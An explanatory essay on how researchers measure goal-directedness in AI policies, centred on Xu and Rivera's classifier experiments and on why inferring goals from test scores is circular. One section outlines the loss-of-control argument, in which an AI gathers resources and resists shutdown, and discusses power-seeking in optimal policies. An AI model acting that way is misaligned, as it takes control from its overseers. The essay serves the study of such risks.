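# Test Performance as a Measure of Goal-Directedness, and the Problem of Circularity

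## Policies, goals and test performance

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Searching for lost keys is highly goal-directed, while sneezing is not goal-directed at all. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how goal-directed their systems are and whether training makes them so. The most convenient evidence is a system's test score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that work on AI often treats goal-directedness and task performance as the same thing.

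Treating good test performance as the mark of a goal makes the reasoning circular. Training selects for systems that do well on tests, so a researcher who uses this criterion will find that training produces goal-directed systems, whatever it actually produced. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, listed this danger among the limitations of their own method, a program for recognising goal-directed systems.

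### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In the standard picture, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent takes an action, its environment responds, and the agent chooses again. The examples here use a small T-shaped maze. Its stem leads to a junction with an arm on either side, and there is cheese at the end of the left arm.

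A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as "at the junction, having come up the stem". An action is a move available to the agent in that state, such as turning left. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Walk up the stem and turn left at the junction" is a policy for this maze, and so is "walk up the stem and toss a coin at the junction". Even if we count only policies that give one definite action per state, the number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of states. Ten states with four actions each allow 4^10 such policies, a little over a million.

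A reward function assigns a number to states, or to transitions from one state to the next. In the maze it might give 1 for stepping into the arm with the cheese and 0 for everything else. Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, fixes how much less, and the total that an agent collects, its return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.99^15, or about 0.86, and the same reward 17 steps away is worth about 0.84. The shorter route wins by a little. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward would matter. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and several policies may tie for the title.

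A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example, a square grid with walls and one goal square. The states are the agent's possible positions, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

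Murphy, like most of the field, writes that the agent's goal is to maximise expected reward. This is a convenient way to state a mathematical problem, but it can mislead. The experimenter picks the reward function, and the notation does not settle whether the finished policy has a goal, or whether that goal is related to the reward.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward, for instance over a thousand runs through the maze. In testing, the adjustments stop and the experimenter runs the finished policy. Test performance is the reward or success the policy then obtains, such as reaching the cheese on 100 runs out of 100. Experimenters can usually measure it in more than one way. Arghal and colleagues record whether their agent reaches the goal square within one and a half times the length of the shortest path, and what share of its moves are optimal. An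 agent that goes most of the way and then moves back and forth next to the goal can have a fairly high share of optimal moves but still fail to reach the goal.

Capability is what a system can do when it fully applies itself, as opposed to what it actually does. For example, a well-fed mouse that knows the maze but stays asleep in the stem is capable of reaching the cheese, even though it scores zero on the test.

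Researchers use classifiers and probes to study policies. A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, often by giving a probability for each class. The input can also be a policy, with "goal-directed" and "not goal-directed" as the classes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Arghal and colleagues train probes on the activations of a language model navigating their grid to try to read off the positions of the agent and the goal square.

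### Two agents in a maze

Suppose two agents are trained in the T-shaped maze. They always start at the foot of the stem, and the cheese is always in the left arm. The map agent learns an internal map that marks the cheese's location, and at each step it picks the move that leads there. The turn agent learns a single stored response, which is to turn left at the junction. If each agent is tested 100 times under the training conditions, both score 100%.

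The two agents take the same action in every state that the test visits, so they have the same policy in those states. Their returns are therefore equal under any reward function and any discount factor, and a more precise score would not distinguish them. The agents differ in their internal workings and in what they would do in states that the test never reaches.

Psychologists worked on the same problem with rats. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces it to a 1940s dispute between Edward Tolman, who thought that rats learn the layout of a maze and form expectations about it, and Clark Hull, who thought that they learn habits linking a stimulus to a response. A rat that always starts from one arm and always finds food in the same place can succeed either way, so the two kinds of learner look alike during training. To tell them apart, experimenters used a plus-shaped maze.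 If a rat has always entered from the south and found food in the west arm, it has learned to reach the food by going left. When it starts from the north instead, the west arm is on its right. A rat that heads for the place will turn right, while one that repeats the old response will turn left and end up in the empty east arm.

A T-shaped maze can serve the same purpose. *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* (2021), a guide to maze experiments with mice, describes rotating the whole maze 180 degrees while the experimenter and the landmarks in the room stay where they are. The arms look identical, and the experimenter wipes them with an ethanol solution so that the mice can't tell them apart by smell.

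Experiments with rats produced evidence for both sides. Tolman's laboratory found that rats learned to go to a place much faster than they learned to make a turn, but Blodgett and McCutchan found that most of theirs repeated the turn. Further experiments had mixed results, and the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither sort of learner and use whatever cues the situation offers. According to Goodman's review, in mazes with a food reward, most rats go to the place if the experimenter switches the starting point after a little training, but most repeat the turn if the switch comes after a lot of training. Experiments in which rats swim to a hidden platform often don't show this pattern. More of the same training can thus change what a rat has learned without changing its route to the food.

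Changing the test creates its own problems. Blodgett and McCutchan gave their rats one landmark, a reflective disc, and moved it to the other side of the room for the decisive trial. They classed a rat that followed the disc as a place learner. But Goodman points out that running towards a disc may itself be a habit, and later experimenters surrounded the maze with several objects for that reason. Similarly, if the turn agent is given a second stored response, "coming from the north, turn right", it will pass the reversed test too. Adding more stored responses eventually produces a lookup table, a list that matches each observation to an action. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, give the lookup table as the extreme case of a system that clearly does no internal search or reasoning about consequences.

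### Why researchers want to measure goals

People want a measure of goal-directedness mostly because of arguments about the risks of advanced AI. In a typical argument, training leaves a capable system with a goal its makers did not intend. The system pursues that goal in situations they did not foresee. Having more resources and continuing to run help with almost any goal, so the system gathers resources and resists shutdown, and people lose control of it. Every step after the first assumes that the system pursues goals. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes agency, in which it includes the pursuit of goals, as crucial to loss of control. Such an argument does not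 apply to the turn agent, which has no stored response for finding another way round if a gate blocks its path.

A test score covers only part of what loss-of-control scenarios require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Test scores are most direct as evidence of capability. Goals fall largely under propensity, and a high score is much harder to interpret as evidence of that. The report also says that experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is.

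They also differ on whether training yields systems of the kind that the argument supposes. Xu, Ngo and Soto describe a field divided between researchers who expect any sufficiently capable AI to act roughly as the maximiser of some consistent objective and researchers who find the case for this badly flawed. Some recent evidence favours the doubters. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same questions many times over, usually at least 30, and split the resulting error into two parts:

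error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the inconsistent part. Variance's share of the total error, called error-incoherence, runs from 0 for perfectly repeatable mistakes to 1 for mistakes with no pattern. Across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear.

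Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This result is a problem for anyone who assumes that models will pursue goals coherently, but it is weaker evidence that they have no goals. The models date from 2025, and the study measures errors against a target the experimenters chose. High variance is also compatible with having a goal, just as an archer whose arrows scatter around the bullseye may still be aiming at it.

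A trustworthy measure would have practical uses on either view. Xu, Ngo and Soto imagine developers tracking the measure during training and stopping when it passes a certain level. Xu and Rivera add, more hopefully, that a highly capable AI that is not goal-directed would avoid the most worrying failures, and that a developer who wanted to build one would need a way to tell whether it was goal-directed. There is less agreement on what such a measure should detect. Xu, Ngo and Soto, citing the researcher Leo Gao, point out that a system need not explicitly represent an objective to be dangerous. It is concerning enough if the system reliably steers the world towards some condition that conflicts with human values, and keeps doing so when people try to switch it off.

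### What a score can show

It is hard to infer a system's goals from a high score, as the two maze agents show, and a low score is no easier to interpret. If the left arm is closed by a gate too heavy for either agent to move, both score zero. The turn agent bumps against the gate because it can only turn left, while the map agent is there because the cheese is on the other side. As Arghal and colleagues note, consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour.

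*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides the existing approaches into behavioural ones, which go by what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which examine its workings, and questions the assumptions of both. Four answers are in circulation:

- Success shows a goal: a system that reliably brings about an outcome on hard tasks is, for that reason, pursuing it.
- Success must be compared with ability: Everitt and colleagues ask how much of its capability a system uses towards the goal it has been given, so that a weak system doing its best can count as fully goal-directed.
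- A goal is whatever best predicts behaviour: MacDermott and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict what it will do.
- The goal must be found inside: on this view, which Arghal and colleagues support in a moderate form by combining behavioural tests with probes, behaviour alone cannot settle the matter and researchers have to examine what the system represents internally.

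## A classifier built to recognise goal-directed policies

Xu and Rivera's method grew out of a fellowship project. In early 2024 Dylan Xu, mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, tried to define mathematically the behaviour assumed in arguments about dangerous AI. Xu, Ngo and Martín Soto posted a first version on an online forum as *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. A follow-up post in April 2024, *Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies*, applied the method to a simple computer game. Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera then extended it to language models and presented the result as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first post uses "coherence" for what the paper calls goal-directedness.

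If a policy counts as goal-directed whenever it is optimal for some reward function, then every policy is goal-directed, because one can always write a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for anything else. A taxi that drives in circles, for example, is optimal for a reward function that rewards driving in circles. Xu, Ngo and Soto considered accepting only simple reward functions. But many reward functions can share the same optimal policy, and a single reward function may have several optimal policies, so it is unclear which reward function's simplicity should count. They instead considered the probability of getting a particular policy by picking a reward function at random and optimising for it.

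### Drawing policies at random

The definition relies on different ways of picking a policy at random in a given environment.

- **Uniform policy sampling (UPS)** picks an action at random in every state and ignores rewards altogether, so every possible policy is equally likely.
- **Uniform reward sampling (URS)** picks a reward function at random, then picks a policy that is optimal for it. In the basic version every transition gets its own reward, an independent draw from the numbers between −1 and 1. The range doesn't matter much, since multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged.
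- **Uniform sparsity sampling (USS)** works like URS but puts rewards on only some of the states or transitions, with zero or almost zero everywhere else. In the first experiments the number of rewarded transitions was itself random, anywhere from one to all of them, so about half carried a reward on average.

Sparse rewards appealed to the researchers because a reward function with few entries is short to write down, which makes sparsity an easily computed substitute for simplicity. Vanessa Kosoy, who has proposed a related definition, measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies the utility function, a length that no algorithm can compute in general. Sparse rewards should also favour far-sighted policies, because a policy that looks only one step ahead will not find a reward twelve steps away.

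The goal-directedness G of a policy π is the ratio of two probabilities:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

The numerator is the chance of getting π by optimising for a random reward function, and the denominator is the chance of getting it by picking actions at random. If G is above 1, π is more common among optimised policies than among random ones. A researcher can also put USS in the numerator, or compare USS with URS to see whether a policy looks optimal for sparse rewards in particular. Since no realistic agent is exactly optimal, Xu and Rivera also allow sampling policies whose expected reward is within some margin of the best.

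G depends only on what the policy does, so a lookup table and a planner that choose the same action in every state get the same G. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore write that a policy is "optimal for" a reward function, rather than "optimising for" it, to avoid suggesting anything about the policy's internal structure.

### From the ratio to a classifier

G is very hard to calculate directly in all but the smallest environments. Any given policy is optimal for only a tiny share of reward functions, so a researcher who draws reward functions at random may never find one for which it is optimal. Optimality is also sensitive to small changes in reward. If two routes to a reward are equally good, a tiny bonus on one makes every policy that takes the other suboptimal.

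Xu and colleagues got round this by training a classifier to guess where a policy came from. Imagine tossing a fair coin and drawing a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. The classifier receives the policy, without the result of the toss, and gives a probability p that the coin landed heads. An ideal classifier gives exactly the probability that follows from Bayes' rule:

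p = ½ P(π | URS) / [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)]

The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π | UPS) turns the right-hand side into an expression in G alone:

p = G / (G + 1)

Solving for G gives

G = p / (1 − p)

which is the odds that the policy came from URS. A policy that leaves the ideal classifier undecided, at p = 0.5, has a G of 1. At p = 0.9, G is 9, and as p approaches 1, G grows without limit. A real classifier only approximates p, and near the top of the scale small errors matter a great deal, since 0.99 corresponds to a G of 99 and 0.999 to a G of 999. An earlier measure by Laurent Orseau and colleagues uses Bayes' rule in a similar way, to weigh the description of a system as an agent against its description as a mere device.

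### A world with two states

An example with two states, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. The reward depends only on the state the agent enters, and staying counts as entering the same state again. URS draws one random number as the reward for A and another for B.

The best policy is to go to whichever of A and B gives more reward and stay there. Each is the better state half the time, and ties have probability zero. The other two policies, always staying and always moving, are never optimal, because each does the wrong thing in one of the two states. UPS gives all four policies the same probability.

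| Policy | In A | In B | P under URS | P under UPS | p | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | stay | move | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Settle in B | move | stay | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Always stay | stay | stay | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | move | move | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an experimenter starts each policy in B and tests whether it reaches A. "Settle in A" passes and "settle in B" fails, although both have a G of 2. "Always move" also passes, with a G of 0. In this world the test score gives no information about G, because the definition of G does not fix a goal in advance. A policy gets full credit even for steering towards an outcome the experimenter did not have in mind.

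If only one of the two states in the example carries a reward, the best policy is to settle in that state when the reward is positive and in the other when it is negative. The probabilities are the same as before, so USS and URS are identical here and no classifier could separate them. The settling policies are also optimal at every discount factor, including 0, so a completely short-sighted agent would settle in the better state and get a G of 2. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies will tend to have low G, but it does not hold in this environment.

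### Ten thousand random decision processes

The first experiment followed the definition closely. The researchers generated 10,000 small Markov decision processes, each with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action led to one definite next state, and every state had a self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. For half of the processes, they drew a reward function by USS and solved for an optimal policy. For the other half, they picked a policy at random. The classifier had to tell the two kinds of policy apart without any information about the rewards.

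They tried several descriptions of a policy as input. One was the raw list of actions with a map of the transitions. Another gave the number of steps the policy took to enter a loop and the length of that loop, since a fixed policy in a finite world must eventually repeat itself. They also counted self-loops and "out-arrows", the states directly reachable from those that the policy visits.

The number of self-loops was the best predictor, followed by out-arrows and then by the distance to a loop. Combining features added only 0.01 to 0.04 to accuracy, and a three-layer neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression, which just takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Policies with many self-loops were more likely to be random, while policies with many out-arrows were more likely to be optimal. This makes sense because a random policy picks a self-loop in at least a quarter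 of the states on average, whether or not those states are worth staying in, but an optimal policy stays only where it can't do better by leaving.

The researchers took these features from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) that under certain conditions optimal policies tend to keep their options open. With no discounting, for instance, they tend to head for parts of the environment that offer a larger set of cycles. Xu and Rivera conclude that their metric is connected to power-seeking. The connection is real, but it is weaker support for the metric than it may seem, because Turner's theorems are about optimal policies and the classifier's task was to pick out optimal policies. The features should therefore help the classifier whether or not optimal policies should be called goal-directed.

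Xu, Ngo and Soto also tried to use the classifier to distinguish USS policies from URS policies, but their features and architectures were not good enough. They report that the two sampling methods gave nearly equal results in these small worlds, much as they do in the two-state example, and suggest that studying sparsity would require a more complicated environment or a better classifier.

The method also worked poorly in worlds with less structure. The researchers randomised the transition probabilities, drew 10,000 reward functions and found the optimal policy for each. The most common policy came up between one and three times, roughly what uniform sampling from a million policies would produce. Random worlds with deterministic transitions gave a similar but slightly weaker result. If optimal policies are spread this evenly, G is close to 1 for almost all of them, however well they pursue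 their rewards. G therefore depends partly on the environment, and a low value may just mean that the environment has no structure for a policy to exploit.

### The Taxi game

Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, takes place on a 5-by-5 grid. The taxi must pick up a passenger at one of four marked locations and deliver them to another. There are 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger location and destination. The taxi has six actions: move in one of four directions, pick up, or drop off. A delivery earns 20 points and ends the game, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10, and any other step loses 1.

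Xu and Rivera replaced these rewards with random ones and trained policies by Q-learning. This algorithm fills in a table, the Q-table, with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, and the finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained 50 Q-tables on URS rewards and 50 on USS rewards, each over 10,000 episodes, or runs of the game. In the USS class, only five of the 500 states (1%) had a nonzero reward. An ensemble of 40 graph neural networks, which take the map of states and transitions into account, then learned to tell the classes apart.

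The researchers tried to keep the networks from relying on shortcuts. Values in the sparse Q-tables tended to be much smaller, so they gave the networks only the resulting actions. They also worried that the networks might learn how much training a policy had received, so they produced some of the policies in both classes with tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences of moves. The best networks reached a test loss below 0.2, but the ensemble included any network with a loss below 0.6. On the usual scale, a classifier that always answers "50%" scores 0.69.

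To test whether the ensemble had learned something like goal-directedness, Xu and Rivera tried it on policies outside the training set. In the comparison of URS with UPS, it rated policies trained on the real Taxi rewards as strongly URS, as they had hoped. They expected policies from tree search to score higher still, since these come from explicit planning, but the ratings were about the same and less confident. They were also surprised that the ratings rose when they altered some Taxi policies so that the taxi stayed in place less often.

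In the comparison of USS with URS, the ensemble classed the Taxi policies as URS, although the real game's rewards are fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera's explanation is that a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can return to a good state repeatedly. The April post had found the opposite. Its sparse class used rewards only on terminal states, where an episode ends. Taxi policies looked sparse by that standard, which makes sense because Taxi gives its one large reward at the end. Whether a Taxi policy counts as more or less goal-directed therefore depended on which version of sparsity the researchers had chosen.

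The most damaging result came from policies that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. They borrowed a criterion from John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), which counts a policy as coherent if states can be assigned values such that the policy always chooses the most valuable state within reach, with no rewards along the way. "Always move" in the two-state world fails, because leaving A for B implies that B is worth more, while leaving B for A implies the reverse. "Always stay" fails for a similar reason, so Wentworth's criterion and G reject the same two policies. Wentworth excludes rewards along the way because, with them, any behaviour maximises something, even a rock's.

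Xu and Rivera took trained Taxi policies and randomly changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer optimal for any assignment of values. G should have fallen, but the ensemble rated the scrambled policies about as highly as the originals.

In a further check, Xu and Rivera swapped actions in pairs throughout each policy. In Taxi, this meant swapping south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The ratings did not change, although a taxi that drives away from the passenger wherever it used to drive towards them is unlikely to be just as good at pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that their classifiers were tracking something other than goal-directedness, probably how often a policy stays in the same state. These self-loops had also been the most useful feature in the random decision processes.

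The April post had reported the expected drop after the same kind of scrambling and concluded that its classifiers matched intuition. It used a different sparse sampling method and trained each policy for 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000. Nobody has shown which difference mattered. A result that reverses when such choices change is weak evidence either way. Xu and Rivera moved the Taxi experiments to an appendix and called them inconclusive.

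Xu and Rivera also considered whether Wentworth's criterion might be at fault. If it fitted trained policies, the gap between the Q-value of an action and the discounted value of the best action in the next state should shrink during training, but it grew. This was almost bound to happen, because in a perfectly trained table the gap equals the immediate reward, and every step in Taxi carries a reward or penalty of at least 1 point. They concede that the comparison was probably unfair, and it does not make the classifier any more credible.

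In the April post, ratings of Taxi policies behaved as expected up to about 10,000 episodes of training, then began to decline. The extra training should not have made the policies less goal-directed. More likely, the classifier had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 episodes and did not generalise to policies trained for many more. The post concludes that classifying a model might take about as much computation as training it. In the later paper, the USS ratings stayed flat as training went on, but they were near zero throughout.

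### Language models

A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list its policy as a table, so Xu and Rivera loosened the definition again. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's open seven-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, covers every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. They called this dense loss and treated it as the counterpart of URS. For the counterpart of USS, they calculated the loss on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text.

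Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its fine-tuning had been sparse or dense. They tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, Orca-Math. It correctly ranked one-token models as the sparsest, followed by ten-token models and then dense models. A classifier trained only on ten-token and dense models also rated one-token models as the sparsest. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of over 70% for dense loss, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common classes.

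Xu and Rivera also tried a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that uses pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The classifier labelled it sparse with about 66% accuracy. They tentatively count this as a success, because DPO updates the model only once per text. The guess in the April post was that DPO models would not look very coherent, since DPO has no explicit reward function. Both expectations are reasonable, but the result would have counted against the April one. The 66% is hard to interpret without an independent way of knowing how goal-directed a DPO model is.

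The experiment shows that sparse and dense fine-tuning leave different traces in a model, and that a classifier can recognise them on new data. This falls well short of showing that the classifier detects goals. With both kinds of fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the text of worked solutions, and leaving most of the tokens out of the loss does not obviously give it a distant outcome to steer towards. A one-token loss also gives the model much less to learn from in each text, so the classifier may be detecting how much fine-tuning changed the model. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may be picking up quirks of the fine-tuning process, and they did not test it on other types of model.

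Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard single out the step from sparsity to goal-directedness in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that probes trained on the networks' raw weights identified the task no better than chance. This is only indirect evidence about the Llama result. Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's goal from its weights, whereas Xu and Rivera tried to identify how sparse a model's training had been from its activations, and their models all started from the same weights.

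Later researchers disagree about what kind of method this is. Rajcic and Søgaard treat it as an examination of a system's workings, which fits the Llama experiment. Arghal and colleagues list it among behavioural methods that compare an agent with an optimal policy, which fits the games better.

### How performance came back in

The URS and USS labels are stand-ins for goal-directedness, but in the two-state world and the 10,000 random ones they match their definitions exactly. The researchers sampled a reward function and calculated an optimal policy for it, without training a policy or requiring one to pass a test.

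This approach does not work in larger environments, where nobody can calculate the optimal policies or sample evenly from them. Xu and Rivera place Taxi in this category, although it has only 500 states and known transitions, so standard methods can solve it exactly. They are clearly right about the environments that matter most, such as those in which language models work. Their solution was to train a policy on each random reward function and treat the result as if it were a draw from the near-optimal policies.

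Training does not guarantee a near-optimal policy, so each policy's performance needs checking. The April post states that the trained policies need to "achieve low loss" on their own reward functions because they stand in for optimal ones. The researchers trained both classes for the same number of episodes, but a footnote suggests that controlling for each policy's normalised loss might have been better. Xu, Ngo and Soto had already suggested a similar approach for complicated environments, which was to sample from all policies and give more weight to those that perform better.

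Each of these steps is sensible, but together they change what the label means. "URS" first meant "optimal for a randomly chosen reward function" and came to mean "trained on a randomly chosen reward function, ideally with good results". "UPS" still meant an untrained random policy. A classifier that separates the two may therefore learn to recognise successful training, or merely that a policy was trained. According to the April post, telling URS policies from UPS policies was very easy in practice.

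Even a little training seems to have been enough for the classifier to rate a Taxi policy as goal-directed. To compare URS with UPS, Xu and Rivera trained each of the Taxi policies they were testing for only ten episodes. If the game's usual limit of 200 steps applied, each policy had at most 2,000 steps to explore 3,000 state-action combinations. It can hardly have learned to play well, yet the ensemble rated these policies as strongly URS. The classifier was probably responding more to traces of the training algorithm than to skill. This error is different from measuring test performance, but it would also make trained systems look goal-directed.

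The problem matters because the April post proposes using the method to find out whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, makes models more or less goal-directed. If the classifier has learned to give high ratings to policies that look successfully trained, a high rating after such training would not be evidence of goal-directedness.

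Xu and Rivera acknowledge this in the paper's appendix on limitations. They write that outside toy examples it is hard to establish which policies are goal-directed, and so hard to check what a classifier has learned. They want their classifiers "to not just be measuring the test performance of a policy". Relying on a classifier that did so would mean assuming that policies trained in a certain way are goal-directed, which is the hypothesis Xu and Rivera set out to test.

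## Why scoring by test performance assumes the answer

The training hypothesis is the claim that a given kind of training produces goal-directed systems. A researcher who measures goal-directedness by test performance could argue for it as follows:

1. Training selects policies that score well on the test.
2. Policies that score well on the test are goal-directed.
3. Therefore trained policies are goal-directed.
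4. Therefore the training hypothesis is true.

If training selects high scorers, and high scorers are goal-directed, then trained policies are goal-directed. Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, since selecting high scorers is the purpose of training, so the argument depends on the second. When every trained policy is a high scorer, accepting the second premise already means accepting the conclusion.

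Suppose training in the T-shaped maze produced only turn agents, which repeat a stored left turn. They would all score 100%, and the researcher would report that training produces goal-directed agents. The researcher would report the same thing if training produced only map agents. Only a failed training run could count against the hypothesis, and researchers usually blame a failed run on a faulty algorithm or too little training time.

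Logicians call this begging the question. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, quotes Richard Whately's nineteenth-century definition, which places the fault in a premise that is "plainly equivalent to the conclusion, or depends on it for its own reception". One of Norton's examples is an 1850 complaint that a Dr Brown taught both that we approve of actions because they are right and that they are right because we approve of them. Norton points out that the conclusion of such an argument may still be true, but the argument gives no reason to believe it.

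*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar circularity for agency in general. If researchers infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes the working definition of agency, and a system that mimics an agent will count as one. The paper cites work on agents built to occupy the widest possible range of actions and states, which can perform as well as agents built to maximise reward. Its example of the opposite error is a poker game that the best player loses because of the cards. The argument covers brains and cultured neurons as well as software. The circularity is more direct for trained software, because training produces the behaviour that observers then treat as the mark of agency.

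### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a pass deserves. Writing H for the training hypothesis,

P(H | pass) = P(pass | H) P(H) / [P(pass | H) P(H) + P(pass | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking the hypothesis is 50% likely, and that 95% of trained policies would pass the test if the hypothesis were true and 90% would pass if it were false. (These figures are invented, but pass rates should be high in both cases when training selects for passing.) After seeing a policy pass, the researcher should believe the hypothesis with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a different test had pass rates of 80% when the hypothesis is true and 20% when it is false, a pass should move the researcher from 50% to 80%, even though fewer goal-directed systems would pass that test.

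Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. It is 4 for the better test and about 1.06 for the worse one, so it would take 26 independent passes on the worse test to provide as much evidence as one pass on the better. But real passes are not independent. A thousand runs of the same algorithm on the same maze repeat one experiment, because if stored turns are enough to solve the maze once, they are enough every time.

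The circular argument uses one wrong number, the pass rate for policies without goals. Treating every high scorer as goal-directed assumes this rate is 0%, whereas in the example it is 90%. At 0%, a single pass takes the researcher from 50% confidence that the policy is goal-directed to certainty. Training's selection for high scores is also a reason to doubt the 0% figure, since it raises the pass rate of whatever policies training produces, whether or not they have goals.

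A failure on the worse test would be more informative than a pass. A failure has a probability of 5% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false, so it should lower the researcher's belief to about 33%. But developers discard or retrain the policies that fail. If a researcher sees only policies that passed, the pass rate is 100% under either hypothesis, so another pass should not change the researcher's belief.

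### Four different faults

Accusations of circularity are common in psychology. *The Problem of Circularity in Evidence, Argument, and Explanation* (2011) reviews several and examines whether circularity is really the underlying problem. The same question matters for test scores because they can mislead in several ways that have different remedies.

If a researcher defines goal-directedness as scoring well, the training hypothesis is true but trivial, because it means only that training produces high scores. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed definitions of this sort for physics in 1927. According to Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Bridgman held that measuring with rulers and timing electromagnetic pulses yield, strictly speaking, two different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". A standard objection is that such a definition makes every measuring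 operation automatically reliable. A researcher could still speak of "goal-directedness-1" without error. The error would be to drop the "1" and use the result in an argument about systems that resist shutdown, because that argument requires much more than a high score.

Scoring by test performance begs the question only if a goal is defined as more than a high score. Suppose a researcher uses the ordinary definition, that a goal is something the system would pursue by other routes if the usual one were blocked, but still accepts a high score as proof that the system has one. The researcher can justify this only by assuming that training gave the system a goal, which is what the test was supposed to show. More test scores would not help, because the argument would still rest on that assumption.

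Weak evidence is a lesser fault than circularity. A researcher who says that high scores slightly favour the training hypothesis, and raises their confidence in it from 50% to 51%, has reasoned correctly and without circularity from a poor test. A better test would give stronger evidence. Much of what people criticise as circular may be weak evidence reported with too much confidence.

A classifier like Xu and Rivera's learns from labels that record how each policy was produced. Test scores can contaminate these labels too, if a policy has to score well to receive its label. The usual check, measuring the classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen, will not catch this error because the labels on those examples come from the same source. A classifier that had learned only to detect successful training could still be right about nearly all of them.

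Xu and Rivera's warning about measuring test performance covers both this contamination and begging the question. The contamination happens when the researcher builds the classifier, and the argument becomes circular later, when someone uses the classifier's ratings as evidence that training produces goals.

### The missing premise

Inferring goals from high scores would be legitimate given the further premise that systems without goals rarely do well on the test. That premise needs support that does not assume the high scorers have goals. Some people argue for it from the nature of the task, on the grounds that success on hard enough tasks requires a goal. One could also test it by building systems that plainly have no goals and seeing how they score.

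The premise is false for the T-shaped maze, because a single stored turn is enough to solve it. The premise is more plausible for a maze whose walls and cheese move before every trial, since a stored list of turns would have to cover every layout.

The pass rate to estimate is that of the goalless policies that training would select. Training favors policies that score well, so if some arrangement of stored responses would score well at Taxi, training may find it. The pass rate of these goalless policies could therefore be close to 100%, even though almost any policy that picks its actions at random will do badly. A method that contrasts trained policies with random ones, as Xu and Rivera's comparison of URS with UPS does in practice, leaves this rate unknown.

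### Thermometers without a known temperature

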